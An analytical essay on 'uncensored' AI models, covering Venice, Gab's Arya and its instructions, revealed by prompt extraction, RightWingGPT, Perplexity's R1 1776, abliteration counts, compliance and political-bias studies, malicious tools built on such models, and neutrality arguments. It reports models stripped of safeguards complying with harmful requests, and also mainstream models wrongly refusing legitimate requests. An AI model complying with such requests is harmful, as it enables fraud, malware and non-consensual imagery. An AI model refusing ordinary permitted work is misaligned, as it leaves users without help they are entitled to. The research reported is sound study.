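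Uncensored models are only part of Venice's business. 10a Labs counted 144 models for text, images, video and sound on the service, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Venice charges $0.20 per million input tokens (pieces of words) for its standard uncensored model and $0.50 for its uncensored role-play model. It also sells image generators for sexual content. A company with this catalogue doesn't need to believe that refusals are wrong, because it can offer both cautious and uncensored models and let customers choose.

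Volunteers have repackaged the model that Venice commissioned and give it away. 10a Labs found 73 of these copies, so anyone with a good enough computer can run the model for free. Venice's remaining selling point is convenience, since it runs the model on its own equipment.

### Gab and other openly partisan makers

Torba wants an assistant that holds particular beliefs. In February 2024 WIRED reported that Gab had launched 91 chatbot characters, including Adolf Hitler and Donald Trump, with Arya as the default. When given prompts designed to reveal its instructions, Arya produced a list of things it was supposed to believe, including that the Holocaust narrative was "exaggerated", climate change was "a scam" and the 2020 election was "rigged". It was also supposed to oppose vaccines and to treat the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that white populations are being deliberately replaced,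 as "a valid phenomenon".

A chatbot's account of its own instructions can be invented, but this one is believable because Arya's answers matched the list, including the claims that Trump had won in 2020 and that climate change was a scam. Torba also did not deny building the model this way when WIRED contacted him. He presented it as a selling point.

Hartford removes rules so that the owner can write new ones, but Gab wrote these rules for its users in advance. One told Arya to "always" call people "illegal aliens" and never "undocumented immigrants", which restricts what the assistant may say just as a ban on the first phrase would. xAI asked Grok for good evidence to support politically incorrect claims, whereas Gab gave Arya the conclusions.

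Torba argues that every chatbot carries its creators' bias, which at the large technology companies is usually left-wing. He also says those companies worry so much about safety that their tools are "effectively useless". If every chatbot is biased, Arya must be too, yet Torba told WIRED that Gab's platform is "unbiased and uncensored in that it allows various views to be presented".

He can reconcile the two statements by distinguishing the platform, which carried various views, from the assistant. Gab also offered a Joe Biden character, a transgender-rights activist called Dakota, and Far-Left Helen, who described Gab as part of a far-right extremist movement. Users could build characters with any worldview. But Arya was the default, so someone who asked Gab AI whether the climate was warming would get Arya's answer unless they chose a different character. Judging by her name, Far-Left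 Helen may also be a conservative's idea of what a left-winger sounds like.

It is unknown how much of Arya's character comes from its prompt and how much from its training. WIRED could not determine which company's model Gab was using, and the Blue Square Alliance notes that Gab has published nothing about how it trained or moderated the system. The Alliance infers from Arya's inflammatory posts that Gab either left out the usual safeguards or overrode them. The leaked list favours the second explanation, at least for the 2024 version, because it told the model to believe Holocaust denial, which is enough to explain why the model expressed it.

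Other fringe sites have made less polished attempts. The owner of 8kun, a message board where the QAnon conspiracy theory flourished, was training a model on the board's own posts, and WIRED found its replies "practically incoherent". Users of 4chan, another message board, instead adapted a copy of Meta's Llama model, which could already write coherent sentences.

By November 2025 the New York Times was treating such products as a category. *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America's Political and Cultural Wars* (Myers and Thompson, 2025) described Arya and another assistant, Enoch, as made specifically for right-wing users, according to a published summary. Arya has also begun to be compared with the largest products. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reports on a comparison that tested Arya, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude and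 DeepSeek on political questions.

### RightWingGPT, a slant built as a warning

Rozado, the researcher who found that the early Grok leaned left, had already built a right-leaning model without a social network behind him, to show how easily it could be done. He took a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, closely related to the one behind ChatGPT, and trained it further on 5,282 pairs of prompts and replies, some of which another model had produced by rewording his examples. In the description quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023), he says he wanted the model to show the opposite of ChatGPT's biases and named it RightWingGPT "half-jokingly". Its replies favoured the traditional family, Christian morality and low taxes, and opposed drug legalisation and government regulation.

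The computing for RightWingGPT cost only $300, according to Rozado's report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. That paid for adding a slant to an existing model, which OpenAI had already paid to teach language and facts. Rozado could not afford to host RightWingGPT for the public, so he offered access to researchers who contacted him.

Rozado built the model to demonstrate a risk he was warning about. Fox News' *Get ready for RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT* reports his concern that "politically aligned AIs" could polarise society further. He and Hartford both expect each political camp to have its own assistant, but Hartford regards this as fair and Rozado thinks it could be dangerous. Hartford thinks the source of answers people shared was never neutral, so they lose little by leaving it. Rozado also thinks ChatGPT is biased, but he worries about what happens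 when everyone can choose an assistant that agrees with them.

Others have since obtained similar results in both political directions. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned to reflect specific political ideologies* (2024) describes how researchers gave a model a question with two sample answers, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, and trained it to move towards one kind and away from the other. They took some of their material from politically biased platforms and made different models lean left or right as they chose. In a later report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado cites studies in which cheap retraining also produced moderate models, and concludes that a left-leaning bias "is not inevitable".

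xAI had more difficulty with a different method. The New York Times found that about a third of Grok's answers moved left while xAI was trying to move them right. The Times measured the effect of a few general lines in a prompt, which Grok had to apply to every topic. Rozado and the Brown researchers could instead show their models what a right-leaning answer to each question looked like.

### Perplexity and Chinese censorship

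Perplexity, an American AI search company, wanted to use R1, a capable open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but objected to the limits the Chinese government had imposed on it. On topics that China censors, R1 tended to avoid the question and repeat approved Communist Party messages, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. eWeek quotes Perplexity as saying it could not use the model's "powerful reasoning capabilities without first mitigating its bias and censorship".

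Perplexity gave R1 further post-training and released the result as R1 1776. The name refers to the year of American independence, and eWeek explains it as a commitment to freedom of information. On the model's download page, Perplexity claims that the model gives "unbiased, accurate, and factual information".

To test this, Perplexity collected more than 1,000 questions on sensitive subjects in several languages. Human reviewers and AI judges then estimated how likely each model was to evade a question or give an "overly sanitized" reply. This broader measure suits the problem better than counting explicit refusals, because a model can recite an official statement without explicitly refusing.

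A canned official answer is harder to correct than a refusal because someone has to decide what the model should say in place of the party's statement. For many questions, the evidence settles that. Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, for example, and a model that avoids saying so leaves out a fact. But the dispute over how Taiwan should be governed involves values as well as facts, and an answer that sounds unbiased in San Francisco may reflect American opinion. Perplexity's test measures evasion, so it could show that the new model answers such a question directly, but not that the answer is neutral.

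Perplexity also uses "uncensored" more narrowly than Hartford does. Its stated aim was to remove one government's political censorship, which doesn't require the model to explain how to make a bomb. Someone could welcome R1 1776 whether they approve of ordinary safety limits or dislike them.

### How many there are, and why they last

Most people who publish uncensored models haven't written an essay explaining why, so we can't infer much about their motives from how many there are. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models, for terms associated with uncensored models and found 17,727 candidates. An AI model sorted them and rejected 30.3% as false matches. Of the rest, 3,471 were original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 were repackaged copies. Most of the others were blends of several models.

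Nobody checked the AI's sorting against human judgement, so the totals are approximate. The study also counts entries on the site, so one programmer who posts several slightly different versions of a model adds several to the total. It covers only one platform and leaves out models shared elsewhere.

Makers published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months up to October 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. 10a Labs attributes the increase mainly to new software that does with a simple command what used to take skill. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. Most of them (61%) have published only one uncensored model, which looks more like hobbyists trying something out than a movement with a political programme.

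Dolphin's popularity also has a practical explanation. On GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model, and Dolphin models power 30% of them. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's inclusion in a widely used catalogue of ready-to-run models, which lets programmers install it with one command. Many of those programmers may not know Hartford's reasons.

Most people who alter Chinese models do not seem to share Perplexity's motive either. Chinese models made up 1% of new uncensored entries in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, and their share has stayed near half since. 10a Labs found no sign that the makers preferred these models because they were Chinese. They used Qwen, Alibaba's model family, because it was good, free and widely available.

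In May 2026, an NPR reporter found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose refusals had been removed by direct editing, up from about 600 in 2024. That is more than all the original models 10a Labs counted, even though it excludes models uncensored by retraining. NPR's figure is two months more recent and probably includes repackaged copies, which 10a Labs counted separately. 10a Labs also cites earlier studies that found 8,608 and 11,000 uncensored models. The definitions vary too much to compare these numbers, but both 10a Labs and NPR found rapid growth.

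Copies make these models hard to withdraw. A newly altered model is often too large for a home computer, so volunteers compress it by storing its parameters less precisely and post the smaller version under their own names. Each original has been repackaged 2.4 times on average. If Hugging Face deletes the original, the copies remain under other accounts and on other sites, and anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it offline.

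Copies are unevenly distributed. One maker's 192 models have roughly 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, while other makers' models average fewer than two. An obscure model with no copies could still disappear if its maker deletes it, so the persistence that 10a Labs describes is strongest for the models people want most.

Copying is also much more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so 10a Labs argues that acting against a few copiers would reduce supply more than acting against the many makers. One of those accounts, which had 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. 10a Labs says the account's copies survive elsewhere but does not say how many. Acting against the copiers would also affect commercial products, because these volunteers repackaged Venice's model too.

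In April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of altered models. Andy Ogles, a Republican, said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available the software was "on kind of the black market". Hugging Face and GitHub are two of the main public sites where programmers share their work, not black markets, as the report carried by WYSU points out. The developer who worries about concentrated power told NPR that he is preparing for the day such sites take the models down, so that his program will still be available.

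## What do uncensored models do that the originals would not?

The demonstration in Congress showed that altered models will answer dangerous requests, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) measured how often they comply. Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer at Drexel University, found 8,608 entries on Hugging Face that appeared to be models with weakened limits. He sent 20 of them and five unaltered models the same 50 requests, all of which a cautious assistant should turn down. On average the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%.

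These figures are not an exact before-and-after comparison, because Sokhansanj did not test the originals of most of the 20 altered models. With only five unaltered models, a single one can also shift their average considerably. A small unaltered DeepSeek model complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%.

The requests covered subjects such as making methamphetamine, election disinformation and Holocaust denial. DeepSeek's R1 drafted them and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. He avoided the standard safety tests because the people who alter models may have trained on them. Some requests were unsafe only under Chinese regulations, including a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty, ideas for organising an unauthorised strike in Shenzhen, and a post questioning the Communist Party's part in the Cultural Revolution. The unaltered models often complied with such requests.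 In most democracies these are ordinary political speech, so a compliance rate depends partly on whose rules define "unsafe".

### Why two averages circulate

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* gives Sokhansanj's result as 74.1%, the figure in the September 2025 preprint of the study. The version published in October gives a different figure for the same 20 altered models. A DeepSeek model scored the models' replies for the preprint, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored them for the published version.

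Sokhansanj labelled 300 replies by hand and compared five candidate judges against his labels. On whether a reply complied, the DeepSeek judge agreed with him 89.0% of the time and GPT-5 99.7%, so 80.0% is the better figure. However, Sokhansanj also edited the requests and was the only person to label the replies. GPT-5's agreement with him means that it applies his standard consistently, but other readers might judge compliance differently.

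### Why size hardly mattered

Some altered models with about 14 billion parameters complied at least as often as models with 70 billion. Sokhansanj attributes this to the method and the training examples, which seem to matter more than model size. That is plausible because the test measured only willingness, and agreeing to write a fraudulent email takes no more ability than refusing to, though writing a convincing one does take ability.

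The finding may not apply to smaller models. All 20 had at least about 14 billion parameters. The most common size among the 8,608 entries was about 8 billion, which suits a home computer.

### What a compliance rate leaves out

Sokhansanj's 80.0% figure includes partial as well as full compliance. The preprint's example of partial compliance is a reply about making a dangerous substance that offers a few vague sentences and no real guidance. A detailed recipe that would fail in practice also counts, because the judge assessed whether the model had answered, not whether the answer would work.

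Sokhansanj argues that altering a model reduces its ability only slightly, because only about 3% of the altered models' replies were errors or nonsense. That is weak evidence, since a fluent but wrong answer would not be counted in that 3%. The test also omits the legitimate requests that Hartford complains mainstream models refuse, so someone choosing a model to help with a violent novel would learn little from it.

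The increase in compliance also varied widely by subject. Compliance with harmful instructions, such as a request for a phishing script aimed at elderly people, rose from practically zero to more than 75%. Compliance with requests for biased or stereotyped content rose least. Sokhansanj suggests that the people who alter models do not make such content a priority. Alternatively, the models may no longer refuse these requests but still disagree with their premises. A model asked why women are biologically unsuited to leading technology companies might reply that they aren't, which the scoring can count as a refusal.

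### Does the slant go with the refusals?

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) directly compares two models' answers to political questions with the answers of copies that volunteers had edited to suppress refusals. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested Bolt, a model from the American chipmaker Nvidia, and a recent version of Alibaba's Qwen. He asked each model and its edited copy the same questions about the status of Taiwan and the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

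Ko gave the models pairs of opposing statements, such as "Taiwan is not under the jurisdiction of the PRC" and "Taiwan belongs to the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). He estimated how likely each model was to say yes to each statement and subtracted the second probability from the first. A model that says yes to Taiwan's side 60% of the time and to Beijing's side 20% scores +0.4. A score of +1 means the model always sides with Taiwan's constitution, and -1 means it always sides with Beijing. He asked in English, in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and in the simplified ones used in mainland China.

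| Average score on 16 pairs about Taiwan's status | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, uncensored | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | -0.07 | -0.36 | -0.15 |
| Qwen, uncensored | +0.20 | -0.15 | +0.20 |

Uncensoring barely changed Bolt, which had almost never refused. Qwen's score moved towards Taiwan's side by 0.2 to 0.35, but stayed negative in simplified Chinese. The uncensored Qwen still answered yes to "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China", with a probability of 77% in traditional Chinese, 80% in English and 98% in simplified Chinese.

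The change was larger on the 1989 protests. The original Qwen refused 23 of 27 open questions about them, and the uncensored copy refused none. Removing the refusals also removed some of the model's slant. Before the edit, Qwen was about equally likely to agree that the army had fired on civilians and to agree that it had not, and afterwards it clearly favoured the true statement. Yet the uncensored Qwen still used Beijing's official phrases for the protests, such as "political turmoil", as its own description. When asked in simplified Chinese, it was also more likely than not to agree that the movement was a "counter-revolutionary riot" and, when asked separately, that it was a peaceful pro-democracy movement.

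Bolt's uncensored copy was more inclined than the original to say yes to almost anything. Asked in traditional Chinese whether Taiwan is a country, it said yes with a probability of 51%, up from 22% for the original. Asked whether Taiwan is part of the PRC, it said yes with a probability of 60%, up from 42%. Someone who asked only one of these questions would have concluded that uncensoring had changed Bolt's politics, in a direction that depended on the question.

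The choice of characters affected Bolt far more than uncensoring did. The original affirmed the same sentence, that Taiwan is part of the PRC, with a probability of 91% in simplified characters and 6% in traditional ones. Ko examined 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that those in simplified characters used Beijing's terms for Taiwan 3.7 times as often. This is consistent with models learning the slant from their training text, but Ko did not show that Bolt or Qwen had learned from those documents.

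A system prompt had a much stronger effect. When Ko added four sentences setting out Taiwan's position, the uncensored Qwen scored between +0.93 and +0.97. A prompt setting out Beijing's position would presumably work too, but Ko did not test one. This supports Hartford's view that the owner of such a model can give it values, though without instructions the model keeps the values it already has.

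Ko has a political stake in the subject, and he measures the models against his own country's constitution. His wording also affected the results, since every model's score rose when he replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the state's official name with the familiar one added. But the scores before and after uncensoring come from the same questions, so a bias in the wording should affect both. The test's narrow scope is a greater limitation, because Ko used two models, both heavily compressed, and looked at one dispute between two governments.

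### The left–right slant is untested

Neither Ko nor Sokhansanj measured whether uncensoring changes a model's views on abortion, taxes or immigration, the kind of slant Musk complains about. There is no sound before-and-after evidence, so the claim that an uncensored model is politically neutral, or right-wing, is untested. Research on where the slant comes from suggests that much of it would remain after uncensoring.

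*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used questions from surveys of American voters to compare three models before and after post-training. The models moved from near the political centre to close to strong Democrats. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), which analysed 88,110 responses from 11 models, also found that models were generally further left after post-training, but warned that such measurements are often unstable.

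The three models in the voter study gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, which could reflect moderate views or merely inconsistent ones. Models without post-training follow instructions poorly, so their answers are noisy, and noise pulls an average towards the centre. The result therefore may not show that the training text is neutral and that developers add the slant. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) tested successive versions of OLMo 3, from before and after post-training, and found that all of them leaned the same way on policy, differing only in how strongly.

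Someone who suppresses a model's refusals has no particular reason to expect the slant to disappear, whether it came from the training text or from post-training. The edit does not remove a slant learned from the text, and it targets only one of the habits that post-training taught.

Removing refusals could make a model's political slant easier to see. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that post-training makes models more likely to give neutral answers to political questions. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Google's Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Meta's Llama, and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. If removing refusals also made neutral answers less common, users would see opinions that the original model left out. But a neutral answer is not the same as a refusal, and no one has shown that removing refusals has this effect.

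### An edited model is not the original minus its refusals

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) disputes Sokhansanj's description of the alterations as "surgical". Abliteration is the makers' word for editing out refusals. The study gave original and edited models decisions to make on a subject with nothing to censor. The originals refused none of their 10,800 decisions, so there were no suppressed opinions for the edit to release. The edited models still differed systematically from the originals in optimism, and they used fewer words that express uncertainty. Their stated confidence also changed, rising in one family of models and falling in the other.

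The experiment was not about politics, and one maker had edited all the models. But it suggests that the side effects of an edit vary with the model, so an uncensored model's politics could shift without its maker intending or noticing it.

Retraining a model, as Hartford did with Dolphin, can change more than its refusals, because the new examples also teach it what to say. DeepSeek's R1 is limited both by filters on the company's servers and by habits learned in training. The filters interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive subjects in DeepSeek's own app. People who download the model avoid the filters but still get the trained habits. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that this censorship is "neither a thin detachable mask on a neutral core nor an immutable essence". When Perplexity retrained R1, it also gave the model new content, so its version partly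 reflects Perplexity's own slant.

### Where people put these models to work

10a Labs sorted the 1,643 applications it had found on GitHub by function and, separately, by intent.

Of the projects, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools, and 16% were programs that process documents. The rest included coding tools and 92 projects for sexual role-play or storytelling.

10a Labs classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious in intent and the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It classed none as harmless, so a program that summarises documents counts as ambiguous at best. The malicious group includes hacking, fraud and malware, but also "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which, read broadly, could cover legal erotica. Only nine of the 1,643 applications were dedicated malware generators.

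As with the models on Hugging Face, an AI sorted the applications and no human checked the results. 10a Labs did not measure how many applications the classifier wrongly labelled malicious, or how many malicious ones it missed. Such checks matter because when Sokhansanj compared his five judges, the weakest agreed with him only 68.3% of the time on whether a reply complied. If the classifier had mislabelled one application in ten in each group, the true number of malicious ones would be 493, or 30% rather than 25%.

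Project descriptions are an unreliable guide to intent. A teenager may advertise a simple chatbot as a hacking tool to get attention, and a fraudster has good reason to describe a scam program as a marketing assistant. Security professionals attack their clients' systems to find weaknesses, so an honest description of their software can make it sound like a criminal tool. Some cases are clear, such as a project described as an "Advanced Malware Generator".

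The sample is also skewed. GitHub shows at most 1,000 results for each search, which cut off many projects in Chinese and Japanese. 10a Labs also could not see private software, and criminals have little reason to publish their code, so the 25% is a share of only what people build in the open.

The models behind the malicious tools are often the same ones that run the ordinary chatbots. 10a Labs notes that the makers of hacking tools wrote instructions, connected the model to other software and designed an interface, but did not alter the model further. One of them built both a hacking assistant and a malware generator on a version of Dolphin.

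## Is refusing as little as possible itself a value stance?

The programmers who turned Dolphin into a hacking assistant only had to write instructions for it. Hartford could say that a neutral tool ought to work like this, since the maker of a toaster doesn't decide what the owner eats. Sellers of unfiltered models rely on some version of this argument, usually without spelling it out:

1. When a model refuses a request, its developer imposes values on the user.
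2. When a model does what the user asks, its developer imposes no values.
3. A developer that imposes no values is neutral.
4. Therefore a developer whose model refuses as little as possible is neutral.

Even if refusals impose values, it doesn't follow that refusing as little as possible is neutral. A model that does so still refuses some requests, and those refusals would impose values too. At most, it follows that a developer gets closer to neutrality with each refusal it removes.

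Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can even approximate political neutrality. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, build on that remark to argue that AI developers should try to approximate neutrality, even though they cannot fully reach it. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, reads Raz's book as an argument that a state cannot even approximate neutrality.

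### What a refusal expresses

The claim that refusals carry values has good support. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) treats a refusal as more than a technical denial because it contains moral judgements that developers programmed in or that the model learned. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways models decline, draws on linguistics to make the similar point that a person who refuses can also judge the request, and so side with or against whoever made it. "That would be degrading to her" does this much more than "I can't help with that".

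The classification separates refusals that express disapproval from those that express sympathy, so a developer could remove the disapproval. That would address Musk's complaint about "sanctimonious" AI without changing which requests the model refuses.

Some refusals express nobody's values, as when a text-only model says it can't draw a horse, or when a model won't explain how to kill a frozen program, probably because of the word "kill". When a statute forces a developer to block something, the refusal mainly reflects the legislature's values.

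"Impose" is also a strong word when people can switch assistants. Someone whom ChatGPT turns down can ask Grok or install Dolphin. The word would fit better if every assistant had the same limits.

Refusing can even be a way of approximating neutrality, and Fisher and colleagues list it among eight techniques for doing so. An assistant that declines to tell anyone how to vote favours no candidate in its answer, and the user can easily see that it has declined. Fisher and colleagues rate refusal well on fairness, safety and clarity, but badly on usefulness and on users' control over what they can find out. They add that the technique fails if the refusals fall on only one side.

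An assistant that refuses to endorse political candidates imposes a value, restraint. But one that endorses a candidate whenever asked may push its users towards a party, so someone worried about political influence could reasonably prefer the refusal.

### Neutral in aim, in procedure or in effect

Political philosophers have debated neutrality, mostly that of the state, since at least the 1970s. Liberal neutrality is the idea that a government should not take sides between its citizens' views of how to live. Its supporters see it as religious tolerance extended to every such view, according to *Liberal neutrality on the good*, by the philosopher Richard Arneson. Fisher and colleagues think the same principles apply to private actors such as AI developers. But unlike a government, a company cannot tax or imprison anyone, and in the United States the constitution protects its own speech.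 xAI may therefore be as partisan as it likes, but it can't accurately call a partisan model neutral.

The liberal philosopher John Rawls distinguished several meanings of "neutrality". A policy is neutral in aim if the people who adopt it don't intend to favour any particular view of life. It is neutral in procedure if they can justify it without appealing to contested values, and neutral in effect if it leaves every view equally well off. As Klosko notes in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, Rawls claimed only neutrality of aim for his own theory of justice.

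A developer can have a neutral aim in refusing as little as possible. Hartford comes close, since he wants every group to have a model that suits it. Musk's aim isn't neutral, because he advertises Grok by the opinions it gives. But outsiders can't see an aim directly, and one company may have several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that this problem led some philosophers to judge a state by the reasons it gives in public rather than by its aims.

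By that standard, minimal refusal is not neutral, because its defenders appeal to personal freedom, ownership and distrust of large companies, which other people value less. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* makes the general point that a neutrality principle based on equality or individual autonomy "cannot require us to be neutral about all values".

A company can refuse little because of its values and still be neutral. Patten argues in *Liberal Neutrality* that people often have non-neutral reasons for being neutral. In his example, the United States stays out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to please Sweden, which is also staying out. Its motive favors Sweden, but it still doesn't take a side in the dispute. A seller could coherently say that it won't choose between its users' opinions because it values their freedom. It could not then claim that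 only cautious developers have values.

Neutrality of effect is the hardest kind to achieve. Removing refusals helps satirists, crime novelists and fraudsters far more than people who only want recipes. But Patten points out that almost every policy has unequal effects, including the basic liberties. Dull and unpopular faiths, for example, fare worse under freedom of religion than they would under a law that stopped believers from leaving. Anyone who objected to minimal refusal only because it helps some people more than others would have to object to every cautious assistant as well.

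Patten proposes a fourth meaning, neutrality of treatment, under which a policy is neutral if it accommodates rival views equally, whatever the outcome. Suppose a town opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want cricket, so the softball players get their games and the cricketers never find enough people. The town has still treated the two sports alike. Neutrality of treatment is probably the best description of what an honest seller of unfiltered models offers, because every user gets the same permission.

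The comparison is imperfect because the town only supplies the grass people play on, while a model writes the essay itself. A model could agree to argue both for and against immigration and then argue one side badly. Patten also describes a more active kind of equal treatment, in which a town that builds a skateboard park tries to build comparable facilities for other sports. Anthropic's paired prompts, which check whether a model argues both sides equally well, measure something closer to this second kind.

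### The maker still chooses where to stop

Most companies that advertise few refusals still have their models refuse some requests. In 2025 xAI decided that Grok should refuse only when the criminal intent was clear and the harm severe.

Iwasa uses a numerical example to show why no amount of a good is equally fair to everyone. If one citizen wants –4 units and another wants 6, a state that supplies 1 is equally far from both. But if a third citizen wants exactly 1, supplying 1 gives her everything she wants, and no other amount is equally far from all three. People's preferences about how cautious an AI model should be vary in much the same way. Some people want zero refusals, so a developer that chooses zero gives that group exactly what it wants.

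Patten would say that neutrality doesn't require equal distance. A simpler reply is that a company can refuse only what the law prohibits and leave the value judgments to parliaments. This has the advantage that voters can change laws but not a company's refusal policy. But laws differ by country, and deferring to them is a choice with consequences, as xAI's country-by-country limits on pictures of people in revealing clothing showed.

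Dolphin's makers leave the line to the owner, and that is a choice too.

### The training text already has a lean

Even if a model never refuses, its answers come from its training. In Ko's experiment, for example, the uncensored Qwen stopped refusing but still agreed that Taiwan is part of China. According to Fisher and colleagues, bias can enter through the training text, through the people who rate a model's answers, or by design. They also note that answers vary by chance, so even a model that was neutral on average could give a particular user a biased answer.

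Researchers tested four models current in early 2025 on several kinds of political questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused all 30 harmful questions, while Meta's Llama 3.3 answered 30% of them and DeepSeek's R1 answered 83%. When asked for a political opinion, GPT-4o set out several views 99.3% of the time. Llama took a side without acknowledging it in 8.1% of its answers, and R1 did so in 20.8%.

The models that refused less took sides more often. This is only weak evidence that refusing less leads a model to take sides. The four models differ in many ways besides how often they refuse, and GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own. Two people checked 15 answers from each set of questions, with an agreement rate of 75%. The researchers suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may filter their models' answers, which would produce both the higher refusal rate and the lower bias.

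A maker of uncensored models can answer that it did not introduce their political slant. That is a fair defence of its aim, since someone who spends an afternoon removing Qwen's refusals is not trying to promote a position on Taiwan. But users still get the slant, and they have less reason to look for it if the seller has called the model unbiased. A better answer is that a model with few refusals will usually follow instructions to argue the other side, as Ko's uncensored Qwen did, though this only helps users who know there is a slant to correct.

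### Allowing a harm can be a choice

Iwasa uses an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children quarrel, and each asks their father for support. He knows that the older, stronger child will win if he stays out of it, so by staying out he decides the quarrel in that child's favor. Raz concluded from the case that acting neutrally can be unfair. A company that showed its policy was neutral would therefore still have to show that the policy was good.

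Raz also doubted that anyone can tell when staying out is neutral. He imagined a war between Ethiopia and Somalia in which Uruguay, which trades with neither country, could supply something that only one of them lacks. If withholding it hinders that country, Uruguay can be neutral only by starting to help. But most people would say that Uruguay would break its neutrality by sending military supplies after the war had begun. The answer depends on the baseline from which one measures help, and Raz saw no rational ground for preferring one baseline over another.

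Makers of unfiltered models also choose a baseline. They treat a model that does whatever it is asked as normal and count each refusal as interference. A critic can instead start from the world before the model existed, when a stranger who wanted a convincing fake nude needed skill and several hours, and count the model itself as an intervention on the stranger's behalf.

Wojciech Sadurski, a critic of Raz, proposed choosing according to what the parties could reasonably have expected. Neither Ethiopia nor Somalia had counted on Uruguay, so Uruguay hinders neither by doing nothing. Iwasa objects that reasonable people can expect different things in the same circumstances. That is true, but some cases are easy. A woman who posted a holiday photograph in 2018 had no reason to expect that any stranger could make a nude version of it by typing a sentence. By Sadurski's standard, the company that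 made this possible has changed her situation and has not merely declined to intervene.

Hartford's toaster comparison gives the makers a defense. A knife manufacturer can't see what each customer cuts, so it doesn't choose the stabbings, and the same is true of someone who posts a model for download. The defense doesn't cover companies that run their models themselves, such as xAI and Venice, because they process every request and could decline any of them. The objection is therefore weaker against Hartford's Dolphin than against Grok.

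### The people who never typed anything

User freedom is a good reason to let people decide what they read and write, but it does not settle what they may use a model to do to others. Most of the women in Grok's sexualised pictures had probably not requested anything themselves, and they were harmed by strangers' requests.

Under Patten's principle, which follows Rawls, a town acts unfairly if it pays for an expensive lacrosse ground out of general taxes and builds nothing for anyone else. Even if lacrosse is a fine game, people who dislike it are paying for other people's pleasure with money they could have spent on the lives they want. Similarly, the person who requests a faked image gets all of the benefit, while the person in it suffers most of the harm and loses something harder to replace than tax money.

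Patten limits who can claim neutral treatment. He grounds neutrality in each person's fair chance to live by their own values, so he excludes ways of life that deny others that chance. Someone who demanded neutral treatment for such a way of life would be saying that the state must respect his freedom by helping him take away someone else's. A user who says that Grok wrongs him by refusing to undress his colleague in a photo is making a similar claim.

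The makers' best reply is that most people who edit photographs mean no harm, and strict rules would stop a swimwear shop or an adult editing her own picture. They can add that the law can punish abusers, who are the ones at fault. But punishment comes after the picture has spread, and only if someone finds the person who asked for it. A company could also reduce the burden on innocent users by asking for evidence of consent, which a swimwear shop could provide more easily than an abuser.

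This objection is much weaker when applied to words. A crude poem about a senator has a target too, but the senator can answer it, and democracies have long expected politicians to put up with worse. A request for instructions to make a poison falls in between, since there is no victim yet and most people who ask are just curious.

### The case for refusing little

None of this makes minimal refusal a bad policy. Someone can concede that it is a value stance and then defend the values.

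Patten calls the central interest self-determination, meaning a person's interest in pursuing the life they actually want, whether or not others think it worthwhile. Perfectionism, the opposing view, holds that the state may encourage good ways of living and discourage bad ones. A developer acts as a perfectionist if it blocks erotic fiction because it thinks users are better off without it, but it can block a fake nude without having any opinion about how the user should live. Sellers of unfiltered models often complain about both kinds of refusal together, but their argument from freedom is strong only against the first.

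Perfectionists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, that respecting people may mean respecting their ability to reason, which someone who disagrees with you can do by explaining why. A model that gave a good reason for declining, unlike one that refused without explanation, would be treating the user as an adult who might change their mind. But even then the model will not help, however well the user answers.

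Wrongful refusals are the most practical ground for complaint. Fisher and colleagues warn that a refusal could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for its opinion on rights drawn from the UN's human rights declaration, it avoided the question 16.7% of the time and gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time, though reasonable people dispute few of those rights. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models decline to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A tenant trying to get around an unlawful clause in a lease needs that kind of help.

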